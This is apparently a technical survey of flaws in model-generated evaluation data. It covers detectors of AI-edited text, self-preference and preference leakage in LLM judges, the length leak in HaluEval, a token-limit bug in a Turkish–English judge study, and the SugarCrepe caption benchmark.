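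Small edits like these made ordinary AI-text detectors flag many more texts. GLTR, which checks how predictable each word is to a language model, wrongly flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts as AI-written, and 40.9% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. The detectors were poor at distinguishing small changes from large ones. One flagged 47.7% of texts after minor polishing and 52.0% after major polishing.

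In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector specifically for text edited by language models. They had three models edit human texts using varied prompts, measured how much each edited text differed from its original, and trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited text alone. On their own test set, it was 94.0% accurate at separating untouched human texts from texts that a model had edited or written. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, so an outside test is useful.

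In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open models edit 1,000 human texts and tried two kinds of detector. One was a simple classifier that used 14 measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The other was a small version of EditLens.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model-written or model-edited text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance. The simple classifier had an AUC of 0.97 when it compared human texts with texts that a model had written from scratch, but only 0.80 with edited texts. EditLens reached 0.97 on the edited texts. So edits leave traces, but these differ from the traces in text a model writes freely, and a simple classifier may miss many of them.

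How often EditLens classified edited text as human depended heavily on the kind of edit. It did so for 41.7% of texts when the instruction was to fix spelling, grammar and punctuation, 3.9% when it was to add detail, and 4.4% when it was to change the tone. The detail and tone instructions include "Make this longer with more evidence" and "Make this sound more formal and school-like", which are similar to the length and tone perturbations in judge benchmarks.

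EditLens also recognised heavier edits more often. It caught 46.8% of edited texts when the edit had changed at most a fifth of the words, and 96.1% when it had changed between 40% and 60%. Linking words were part of the signature. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times. The editing instructions came from EditLens's own test set, which may have helped it, though it had not trained on them.

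*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that every detector it tested struggled with human peer reviews that a model had polished. A conference that allows polishing needs to separate these reviews from wholly generated ones. If a detector calls a polished review "AI", the result is seriously unfair to the reviewer, but it still gives a benchmark builder evidence that the model's edit can be detected.

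Judge benchmarks are mostly built by editing answers that a language model wrote. Shan and colleagues left out such edits, which is the main gap in the evidence. A detector that only separates human from AI text would be little help, because it would probably flag both the original and the edited answer. The benchmark's builder would need a classifier trained on the benchmark's own pairs.

That classifier's task would be easier than EditLens's in some ways, because it would usually have to learn only one rewriter's habits. But the answers may be short, and the unedited ones may already read like the rewriter's work. Nobody can be sure without running the classifier, but it will probably detect long additions and changes of tone and may miss light corrections.

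### Rewrites are more predictable, typos less

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words w₁ to w_N, it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after seeing the words before it. (In practice, models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) If the model is as unsure at every step as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean more predictable text.

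In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) compared perturbations made by a language model with perturbations made by rules. They started with search questions such as "when does the cannes film festival take place". GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, more ambiguous or padded with redundant information. A separate program added typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model than GPT-4o.

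On average, GPT-4o's rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, and the questions with typing errors had higher perplexity. GPT-4o turned the Cannes question into "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?", adding capitals and a question mark. Perçin and colleagues concluded that unnatural wording couldn't explain why systems did worse on the rewritten questions. That seems reasonable, but the same result means perplexity could help identify the edited version.

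Whether the edited text is more or less predictable than the original therefore also depends on the method. Picking the more predictable text as the edited one might work in a benchmark with model-made edits, while the opposite rule would work in one with inserted typos. It is unclear how well either rule would do, since Perçin and colleagues report averages and not how often a rewrite was more predictable than its own original. Short questions typed in lower case also leave more to tidy up than a chat model's finished answer does.

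### How much repeated paraphrasing removes

If one rewrite leaves traces of the original author, several might remove them. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested this on research ideas. They took 846 computer science papers and had language models propose their own solutions to the same research problems. Models summarised both the papers' ideas and the generated ones, then rewrote the summaries four more times, switching between styles such as technical, brief and simplified.

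Classifiers labelled each idea as coming from a person or a model. The best scored an F1 of 92.3% after the first summary, 83.4% after the next rewrite and 63.2% at the fifth stage, where guessing would score about 50%. Across all classifiers and training set-ups, scores fell by an average of 25.4 points from the first stage to the fifth. Simplifying the text for non-experts obscured the origin most.

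By the fifth stage, the difference between the two kinds of text had faded, but a detector of AI text would presumably have flagged both, since a model had written every sentence. A builder who wants two answers to look alike could therefore try passing both through the same rewriter, but a single pass isn't enough, as Sun and colleagues also found with their paraphrases. Five passes would make the answers more alike, but each pass could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

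How well a classifier recognises paraphrased text also depends on whether it was trained on such text. McGovern and colleagues trained a word-pattern classifier on ordinary text and tested it on text that a paraphrasing program had altered. Its F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the paraphrased answers and lost only about six points for the chat models. An audit of a benchmark should likewise train its classifier on the edited text, because a reward model trained on the benchmark would also learn from that text.

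### Do judges favour their own text?

A signature that a trained classifier can find may have no effect on a judge. The usual concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Wataoka and colleagues offered an explanation the same year that does not require recognition. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they attributed self-preference to familiarity, because judges tended to favour text with lower perplexity.

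Familiarity would be the bigger problem for perturbation benchmarks. If rewriting makes an answer more predictable and judges favour predictable text, even judges unrelated to the rewriter could favour the rewritten answer.

Early measurements didn't account for the fact that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Later studies therefore added a measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used votes from other models as a stand-in for quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that this isn't enough. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may pick its own solution over a correct one only because it can't tell which is right.

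Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If s(a, r) is the probability that the judge prefers answer a to a better answer r, they compute

s(own answer, r) − s(other model's answer, r)

and average it over the questions where both answers are worse than r. A judge that is merely confused should score about zero. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

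In their rerun of the 2024 summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 50%, and gave other models' inferior summaries a probability about 18 to 23 points higher. Each result rests on 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, so the results are weak evidence that models are biased against their own work, but they do cast doubt on the original finding.

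Some self-preference remained after the control, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, though it gave only 58 wrong answers.

The control subtracts any preference that applies equally to the judge's own text and other models' text. A judge that favours all smooth, predictable prose would therefore score zero for self-preference, but it could still be misled by a benchmark in which a model has rewritten only one of the answers.

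### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text from a model related to it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three relationships between the judge and the model that generates training data: they can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

For their main experiment, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against each other. Their score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For example, if GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

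| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero results for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favoured its student, or that the two judges have similar preferences. Both pairs with a high score include Gemini, whose preferences may simply differ from those of the other two. Whatever the reason for the high scores, they don't seem to depend on recognition, because Li and colleagues found that judges had difficulty recognising their own students' answers.

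Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, so they had evidently picked up something from the models whose answers they were trained on.

Still, a student model writes whole answers in its teacher's style, while a rewriter only adds a few sentences to someone else's answer. None of these experiments measured whether a model acting as judge favours answers it has edited. In the early list test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 rarely preferred the answers it had padded, so any preference for its own wording must have been weak there, but the repetition was also easy to spot.

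### Which way the bias would run

Suppose a benchmark tests for length bias by having GPT-4o lengthen one answer in each pair. In a simple model, the judge's preference for the edited answer over the unedited one is

d = q + b + c

where q is the difference in quality, b is the effect of the extra length and c is the effect of GPT-4o's style. If every lengthened answer also carries GPT-4o's style, the benchmark can estimate b + c but can't separate the two. For a judge related to GPT-4o, c may be larger than for other judges, or it may be negative, as the rerun of the summary experiments suggests.

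| Answer that GPT-4o edited | Judge likes GPT-4o's style | Judge dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer | More errors: the judge looks too biased towards length | Fewer errors: it looks too robust |
| Better answer | Fewer errors: its accuracy looks too high | More errors: its accuracy looks too low |
| Both answers | The effects roughly cancel | The effects roughly cancel |

Most builders edit the worse answer, so a judge that is biased towards the rewriter's style would look worse than it should, which can change how judges rank. Suppose GPT-4o lengthens the worse answers, and length alone misleads a GPT judge on 10% of the items and an unrelated judge on 14%. If GPT-4o's style misleads the GPT judge on another 8%, that judge is wrong on 18% and appears to have the stronger length bias, although it has the weaker one. If the builder had edited the better answers instead, the same style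 bias would have made the GPT judge look better than it is.

Editing both answers helps only if the two edits leave similar traces. In the data from Yin and colleagues, Llama edited both answers in each pair, but toward opposite styles, which may leave different traces. A neutral rewrite measures the problem more directly. If GPT-4o rewrites the worse answer without lengthening it and the judge's verdicts still shift, the shift estimates c.

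A dataset builder could also choose a rewriter unrelated to any of the judges, but who made a model doesn't reliably show which other models it is related to. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any answers from Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

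## Hallucination test sets with invented wrong answers

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its source text doesn't support. To test whether a judge or detector can spot hallucinations, researchers need wrong answers, and the cheapest way to get thousands of them is to have a model invent them. The right answers often come from somewhere else, so a classifier may be able to tell the two kinds apart by something as simple as length, without recognising the model's style.

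### Where HaluEval's answers come from

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 examples, which researchers still use widely. In 5,000 of them, people labelled ChatGPT's replies to ordinary requests. The other 30,000 each pair a correct output with an invented one, with 10,000 pairs each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. The length problem is worst in the question-answering pairs.

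The questions, right answers and background passages in those pairs come from the training set of HotpotQA, an older question-answering dataset. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT all three and asked for a plausible but wrong answer. Their prompt described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion the passage doesn't support. ChatGPT wrote two candidates per question, one from a single long prompt and one after receiving the instructions in stages. It then picked the more plausible candidate.

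The right and invented answers in the paper's examples look well matched. For a question about which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the invented one is "U.S. Highway 70". Another pair is "Conservative" and "Labour Party". The prompt also said the invented answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one.

ChatGPT didn't keep to that limit. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the invented answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. The prompt allowed a seven-word answer beside a two-word one, so length would still often reveal the label even if ChatGPT had kept to the limit.

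### What a character count can score

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, pointed out the problem the year HaluEval came out. They worked at Galileo, a company with its own hallucination-detection product, and were choosing datasets for a benchmark. They rejected HaluEval because they thought its invented answers were a poor stand-in for the mistakes ChatGPT makes naturally. For example, they found that the invented answers averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14, and that 90% of the right answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the invented ones.

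A rule that accepts every answer under 25 characters and rejects the rest would therefore be correct on 90% of the right answers and 95% of the invented ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

(90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%

A rule that uses only length, and ignores the text of the question, passage and answer, beats the 50% expected from guessing by at least 42.5 percentage points.

Models from 2023 scored far lower than this rule. In the original test, a model classifies one answer, picked at random from the pair, as containing a hallucination or not. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time, and Claude 2, the best of the eleven models, 69.8%. Li and colleagues suggested that the task was hard because the invented answers looked so much like the right ones. The character counts make that unlikely as a general explanation. Models that had never seen the labels probably didn't associate long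 answers with false ones, just as off-the-shelf judges made little use of the leak in the agent logs. Training a detector on HaluEval's labels would reward it for making that association.

Friel and Sanyal mistakenly described the right answers, which came from HotpotQA, as ordinary ChatGPT output. That makes the dataset worse than they thought, because ChatGPT wrote every invented answer and none of the right ones. A classifier might still pick up ChatGPT's choice of words even if someone trimmed the invented answers to two or three words.

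In current test sets, a classifier can separate invented wrong answers from correct ones almost entirely by length. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including its word count and number of negations, and it reached an AUC of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), word count alone reaches 0.970.

The leak has spread to HaluBench, a later test set that takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples word for word from HaluEval. MedHallu, which pairs conclusions of medical papers with model-written false ones, was built separately but has a similar fault. The six-feature classifier scored 0.821 there and word count alone scored 0.710, so features other than length also help predict the label. In a set of 15,443 answer pairs about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports a mean of 76.5 words for hallucinated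 answers and 35.0 for faithful ones.

### Wrong answers are often longer anyway

Models' natural wrong answers also tend to be longer than their correct ones, so the extra length of invented ones is probably not entirely an artifact. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets without being asked for wrong answers, and GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Length alone predicted the errors with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.73, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. The paper suggests that models add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that an early error leads to further ones.

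Refusals may explain part of the effect, since the paper counts them as hallucinations. When the prompt's examples are short answers like "Paris", a sentence explaining that the model can't answer is unusually long. With such a prompt, Llama refused 19% of the questions in one dataset and 22% in another. But Mistral refused far less often, and length predicted its errors about as well, so refusals can't explain the whole effect.

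The labelling method can also create a link between length and error. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "1813", ROUGE gives a low score to "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". For one set of Mistral's answers, length alone predicted ROUGE's labels with an AUC of 0.934, but predicted GPT-4o mini's labels for the same answers with an AUC of only 0.634.

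Longer responses are more likely to contain a hallucination partly because they make more claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with one claim contains an error 5% of the time and a response with ten claims about 40% of the time. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models' descriptions of chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782.

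A good detector could reasonably give some weight to length, but HaluEval rewards giving it far more than it deserves. *The Illusion of Progress* cites HaluEval's answer lengths as further evidence that hallucinations run long. This is circular, because those lengths compare what ChatGPT writes when asked to invent an answer with the answers in HotpotQA.

### Telling the artifact from the real pattern

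The most direct way to separate the two is to have a model answer the same questions normally, label its answers afterwards, and measure how well length predicts the errors. If length predicts errors better in the original pairs, the difference must come from how the pairs were made. Existing figures allow a rough comparison. Length's AUC was 0.47 above chance on HaluEval (0.97), and 0.12 to 0.23 above chance on the natural errors in *The Illusion of Progress*. On these figures, natural errors would account for a quarter to a half of the length effect in HaluEval, though the questions and models were different.

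*CHORD* (2026) uses HaluEval's questions but has models write their own answers from the passage, with the invented answer serving only as a reference for evaluating them. This removes the difference in authorship between right and wrong answers, but someone then has to label the new answers, and a poor labelling method could bring the length effect back, as ROUGE did.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared supplied answers with freely written ones on a larger scale. It tested 22 detection methods, many of which read a model's internal activity instead of its text. On HaluEval, a crude measure of text similarity alone reached an AUC of 0.98, so a high score there is weak evidence that reading internal activity helps. On RAGTruth, where models wrote freely and people marked the errors, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance.

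Two methods reached AUCs of about 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu considered a genuine success because they classed HaluBench as freely written. But both methods were trained on labels, which is how a detector would learn to use length, and about two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so they may have been detecting length. Testing them on the rest of HaluBench would help settle the question.

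A researcher who wants to use the original answers can balance their lengths. *FlashAttention with Statistics* does this by keeping equal numbers of right and invented answers at every word count. This lowers the AUC of length on HaluEval to 0.500 but leaves only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers. The remaining answers are also unusual, since they include the rare long right answers and the rare short invented ones. Balancing length doesn't balance vocabulary, and a classifier given only the words of the answers still had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.73 on the paper's three test sets, one of which was the balanced HaluBench.

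Another option is to check the detector instead of the data. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a detector that uses a model's confidence in the first word of its answer. This detector might only be tracking length, because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. The paper therefore removes the effect of correctness from both the detector's score and the answer's length, then correlates what remains. The result indicates whether the detector gives different scores to long and short answers that are equally correct.

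On one dataset, the correlation between score and length shrank from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04, so correctness explained nearly all of the original correlation. On TriviaQA, the correlation changed little for two of the three models, for example from −0.23 to −0.18. The paper lists this remaining sensitivity to length as a limitation.

Recent papers that use HaluEval differ in how much they address length. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) say in *HalluSAE* that they balanced their 1,800 examples for length, but they give no figures. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses the dialogue part of HaluEval and reports that length alone scores 0.610 there, far below its detectors. This is a reasonable defence. Others use the question-answering pairs as they are, including a study of judges in which HaluEval was the lesser problem.

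### A token limit that looked like a language effect

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) set out to compare judges' biases in Turkish and English. The English items were HaluEval's question-answering pairs. For each Turkish item, DeepSeek received the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote one answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. DeepSeek itself, Gemini and GLM then judged which answer was faithful.

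Ballı's program used the same function to write answers and to judge them. The function stopped every reply after five tokens because a judge only has to reply "A" or "B", so it also cut off DeepSeek's Turkish answers after a few words. The program didn't crash, and the judges chose between the fragments.

GLM seemed to be bad at Turkish. It scored 0.54 in a first run with 50 items and 0.64 with 500 items (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.68). It scored 0.96 on the English items, so Turkish appeared to lower its score by 32 points. Gemini scored 0.99 on the Turkish items and DeepSeek 0.85, which matched what Ballı knew of their Turkish.

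Ballı then looked for a cause. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, so tokenization seemed an unlikely explanation. GLM's developers reported that its training data was mostly Chinese and English, so limited training in Turkish seemed plausible.

To check whether the language was responsible, Ballı had Gemini write a new set of Turkish answers. GLM scored 0.61 on 200 of DeepSeek's items and 1.00 on Gemini's. This ruled out a general weakness in Turkish and suggested that GLM had trouble with text from one particular generator. The effect differed from preference leakage, in which a judge favours text from a related model, because DeepSeek and GLM come from different companies. Ballı made this effect the paper's central finding.

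The swap had correctly identified DeepSeek's items as the faulty ones. But the program called Gemini through separate code that had no five-token limit, so changing the generator also removed this fault, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the effects of the two changes.

DeepSeek's invented answers averaged about two words, and Gemini's about 45. Ballı noticed this and added it to the theory, reasoning that very short answers give a judge little information, so the judge with the weakest Turkish would be affected most. That was probably true, but it didn't explain why DeepSeek wrote such short answers when asked for wrong ones.

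Finally, Ballı read 20 of DeepSeek's items and found that none contained a proper wrong answer. In many, the "wrong" answer was a polite opener, such as the Turkish for "Of course", followed by a word that broke off. In others, it was an exact copy of the right answer. The paper reports 81.0% openers, 12.2% copies and 6.8% other fragments. With 20 items, every percentage would be a multiple of 5, so these figures presumably come from the paper's automated audit of all the stored items.

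Ballı raised the answer limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out openers. The share of invented answers that were usable rose from 0% to 98.8%, and the average length of the invented answers rose from 2.1 to 20.0 words. GLM's score rose from 0.61 to 1.00.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it couldn't have revealed this fault because every item from DeepSeek had the same defect. The 500 items gave a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. The causal account didn't reveal the fault either, because it started from the assumption that the items were sound.

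### How far one case goes

This is one author's account of one fault in one program, with three judges and one language. Ballı acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim to know how many other datasets have similar faults. Ballı has also published the scripts and the stored log of about 17,800 model calls.

The perfect score after the fix is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 80 items and can't show smaller differences between languages. A judge with slightly worse Turkish could still score 1.00 if the wrong answers are obvious enough. The English and Turkish items also aren't closely matched. HaluEval has factual questions with answers of about two words, while the Turkish items use the question "What do you think about this text?"

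It is also unclear what the headline figure of 0.61 measures. The methods section defines a judge's factual accuracy, and defines "selection" as how often the judge makes the same choice whether the answers are labelled A and B or 1 and 2. The results section calls the 0.61 "selection accuracy" and lists GLM's factual accuracy as 0.845 on the faulty items and 0.99 after the fix. If 0.61 is the consistency score, the fault lowered GLM's accuracy by about 15 points, not 39.

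Gemini's score of 0.99 on the faulty items also suggests that the scores measure consistency rather than accuracy. If 12.2% of the pairs were identical, a judge that guessed on those and got everything else right would have an accuracy of about 94%. A score of 99% fits consistency better, since a judge that always picks the first of two identical answers would be perfectly consistent. Whichever the score measures, the items were plainly broken and fixing them changed the results.

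### A Markdown preference that changed with length

The same study measured whether judges prefer Markdown formatting. Each judge compared two copies of the right answer, one plain and one starting with a bullet point, and chose the more faithful one. The table gives the share of items for which each judge chose the bulleted copy.

| Judge | English, 1–2 words | Turkish, 1–2 words | Turkish, 16 words or more |
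|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek avoided the bullet on very short answers and favoured it on long ones. GLM favoured it throughout, but less strongly on long answers. The right answers were very short in both the faulty Turkish set and HaluEval, averaging 2.1 and 2.2 words. The Turkish ones were short because the token limit had cut them off too. The similar lengths weakened Ballı's first conclusion that the preference didn't depend on language, which was based on similar overall scores in Turkish and English.

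This kind of error is harder to catch than the false language effect, which disappeared once the items were repaired. The formatting preference was apparently real, but its size, and for DeepSeek its direction, depended on which answers Ballı tested. DeepSeek could appear biased against Markdown on a benchmark that adds bullets to two-word answers and biased in favour of it on one that uses full paragraphs.

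Length may not be the only reason for the change, because Gemini wrote the long Turkish answers and DeepSeek wrote the short ones. The two versions also always appeared in the same order. A judge that can't distinguish "X" from "- X" might pick the first, so Gemini's zeros could reflect position bias rather than a bias against bullets. Cutting the same long answers to different lengths and showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations.

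### Checking edits by comparing strings

Ballı's broader argument uses the software-testing concept of a test oracle, a mechanical way of deciding whether a program's output is correct. For example, anyone can check a sorted list by confirming that each item is no smaller than the one before. Writing plausible wrong answers has no test oracle, because someone has to read each answer to know whether it is plausible and wrong.

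If a fixed rule makes the wrong answer, there is something to check against. Let g be the right answer, T the rule and w the wrong answer stored in the dataset. A program can confirm that

w = T(g) and w ≠ g

for every item in a fraction of a second. The first condition shows that the rule ran as intended and the second that it changed something. For a rule with a random element, the builder also has to save the random seed.

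To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but to skip each change at random with a 30% chance. The program skipped 20 sentences and changed 30. Comparing each original sentence with the program's output correctly identified all 50 cases, without model calls or human reading.

The result was guaranteed, because comparing two identical strings always gives a match. It also makes the two methods look more different than they are. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that copied the right answer, and a word count would have flagged most of the rest. Ballı's own audit later used a program to sort the faulty items with a list of openers and a length limit. A rule is better because the builder knows in advance what every item should look like, whereas with a model the builder has to guess which faults to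 look for and may think of a check only after reading the items.

A string comparison also can't show that the edit made the answer worse. *BabelJudge* assumes it did: it applies one of five rules to an existing answer, at two levels of severity, and labels the original as better. No person checks the labels. Dropping the last sentences of an answer usually harms it, but sometimes those sentences were padding.

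Some rules may also leave some answers unchanged. Shuffling needs at least two sentences, and changing numbers needs a number. One rule removes capitalised words and others that look like names, but *BabelJudge* covers Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. If a rule leaves an answer unchanged, the judge must choose between two identical texts, and the result could look like poor judgement in that language. One line of code could count the unchanged items for each rule and language.

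*BabelJudge* is also small, with ten original answers per language and one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B. The judge preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English verdicts (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). The 40 verdicts in each language cover the same ten answers, each padded at two severities and shown in two orders. *BabelJudge* describes its sample as too small for choosing between models. Its rules for altering answers also leave out subtle mistakes and can produce unnatural text.

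### How many items to read

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of generator, language and prompt in a model-written dataset before calculating any results. The builder should also report the average length of the generated answers, the share that copy the right answer, and the share that are fragments or open with conversational filler. If 10% or more are defective, the builder should repair or drop that part of the data.

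The number of items comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one faulty item with probability C, the reader needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The table shows the result for C = 99%. Ballı gives the sample sizes for the first four rows, and the rest follows from the same formula.

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to read for 99% confidence | Chance of seeing a faulty item among 20 |
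|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 21 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 44 | 88% |
| 5% | 90 | 64% |
| 1% | 459 | 18% |

Reading twenty items is enough to catch a fault like Ballı's, which affected every item, but too few to reliably catch an occasional one, such as a rewriter that sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If that happens in 5% of items, someone who reads 20 will miss it more than a third of the time. The formula also holds only if the reader recognises a fault on sight. A Turkish speaker will almost certainly notice an answer that stops after "Of course", but might not notice that a fluent answer meant to be wrong is actually true.

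Ballı never applied the procedure to HaluEval and admits to trusting the dataset because of its reputation. Comparing the lengths of its right and invented answers would have been enough to show the problem. The paper gives the average length of HaluEval's right answers, 2.2 words, but not that of the invented ones. For the repaired Turkish set, the before-and-after comparison gives only the length of the invented answers, so it doesn't show whether the new items have the same problem as HaluEval.

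## Image captions altered by rules, then by ChatGPT

Ballı argued for altering text with fixed rules, because a program can check every edit. Three years earlier, researchers who test models on image captions had moved away from such rules. Their rules worked as intended, but many of the altered captions were so odd that a system could spot them without seeing the image. One group therefore used ChatGPT to write better ones.

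The test shows a model an image with two or more captions, one true and the others slightly altered to make them false. For a photo of a girl in white facing a man in black, for example, the false caption might describe a girl in black facing a man in white. Both captions contain the same words, so the model has to match each colour to the right person. Researchers call this ability compositional understanding. Most models in these tests are versions of CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

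### Captions nobody would write

Three benchmarks use rules to create false captions. VL-CheckList replaces an object, a property or a relation ("Sheep is hardwood"). ARO swaps two words ("The grass is eating the horse") or shuffles the whole sentence. CREPE replaces words, swaps them, or adds "no" or "not".

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, ran two blind baselines on all three. Blind baselines don't receive the image, much as a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't receive the premise. One was Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a model that rates grammar. Each picked the caption with the higher score. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best of 17 CLIP models on each task.

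| Task | Random guess | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, word replaced | 16.7% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, words swapped | 16.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation added | 16.7% | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relation swapped | 50% | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes swapped | 50% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, COCO captions shuffled | 20% | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
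| ARO, Flickr captions shuffled | 20% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| VL-CheckList, object replaced | 50% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attribute replaced | 50% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relation replaced | 50% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

On its own, Vera beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks, and the grammar model did so on four. On the shuffled captions, OPT, an ordinary language model, did even better. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had it choose the more probable sentence, and it was right about 98% of the time.

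The CLIP models scored close to chance on several tasks, so they evidently made little use of these cues. But researchers had started to train CLIP on captions altered by the same kinds of rules and were reporting large improvements.

### How SugarCrepe repairs the captions

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, from COCO, a collection of everyday photos with human-written captions. ChatGPT altered each caption by replacing something, swapping two things or adding something. The researchers left out shuffling, which almost never produces a fluent sentence, and negation, because the word "no" would reveal which caption was false.

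To make a replacement, ChatGPT first listed the caption's objects, attributes or relations. It then proposed a substitute for one of them, using a setting that made its choices more varied, and wrote the new sentence. For example, it changed "A man is in a kitchen making pizzas" to "A woman is in a kitchen making pizzas". Its instructions were to write grammatical sentences that made sense. A human rater compared 100 swapped captions and found ChatGPT's version more sensible than the rule-based one in 68 cases and less sensible in four.

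People then checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were still true. For example, if a caption mentions a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true.

The remaining false captions could still be slightly less plausible or grammatical than the true ones on average. Hsieh and colleagues dealt with this through a step they call adversarial refinement. Let p be the true caption and n the false one, and let M₁ and M₂ be the scores from Vera and the grammar model. Each candidate item has two score gaps:

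g₁ = M₁(p) − M₁(n)

g₂ = M₂(p) − M₂(n)

A positive gap means the true caption has the higher score. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square. The refinement divides the square into a grid and pairs each cell with its mirror image through the centre, where both gaps have the opposite sign. If one cell in a pair holds more items than the other, the refinement randomly removes items from the fuller cell until both hold the same number.

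Take an invented set of 100 items and a grid of only four cells:

| Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Items before | Items in mirror cell | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative | Negative | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Positive | Negative | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Negative | Positive | 15 | 25 | 15 |

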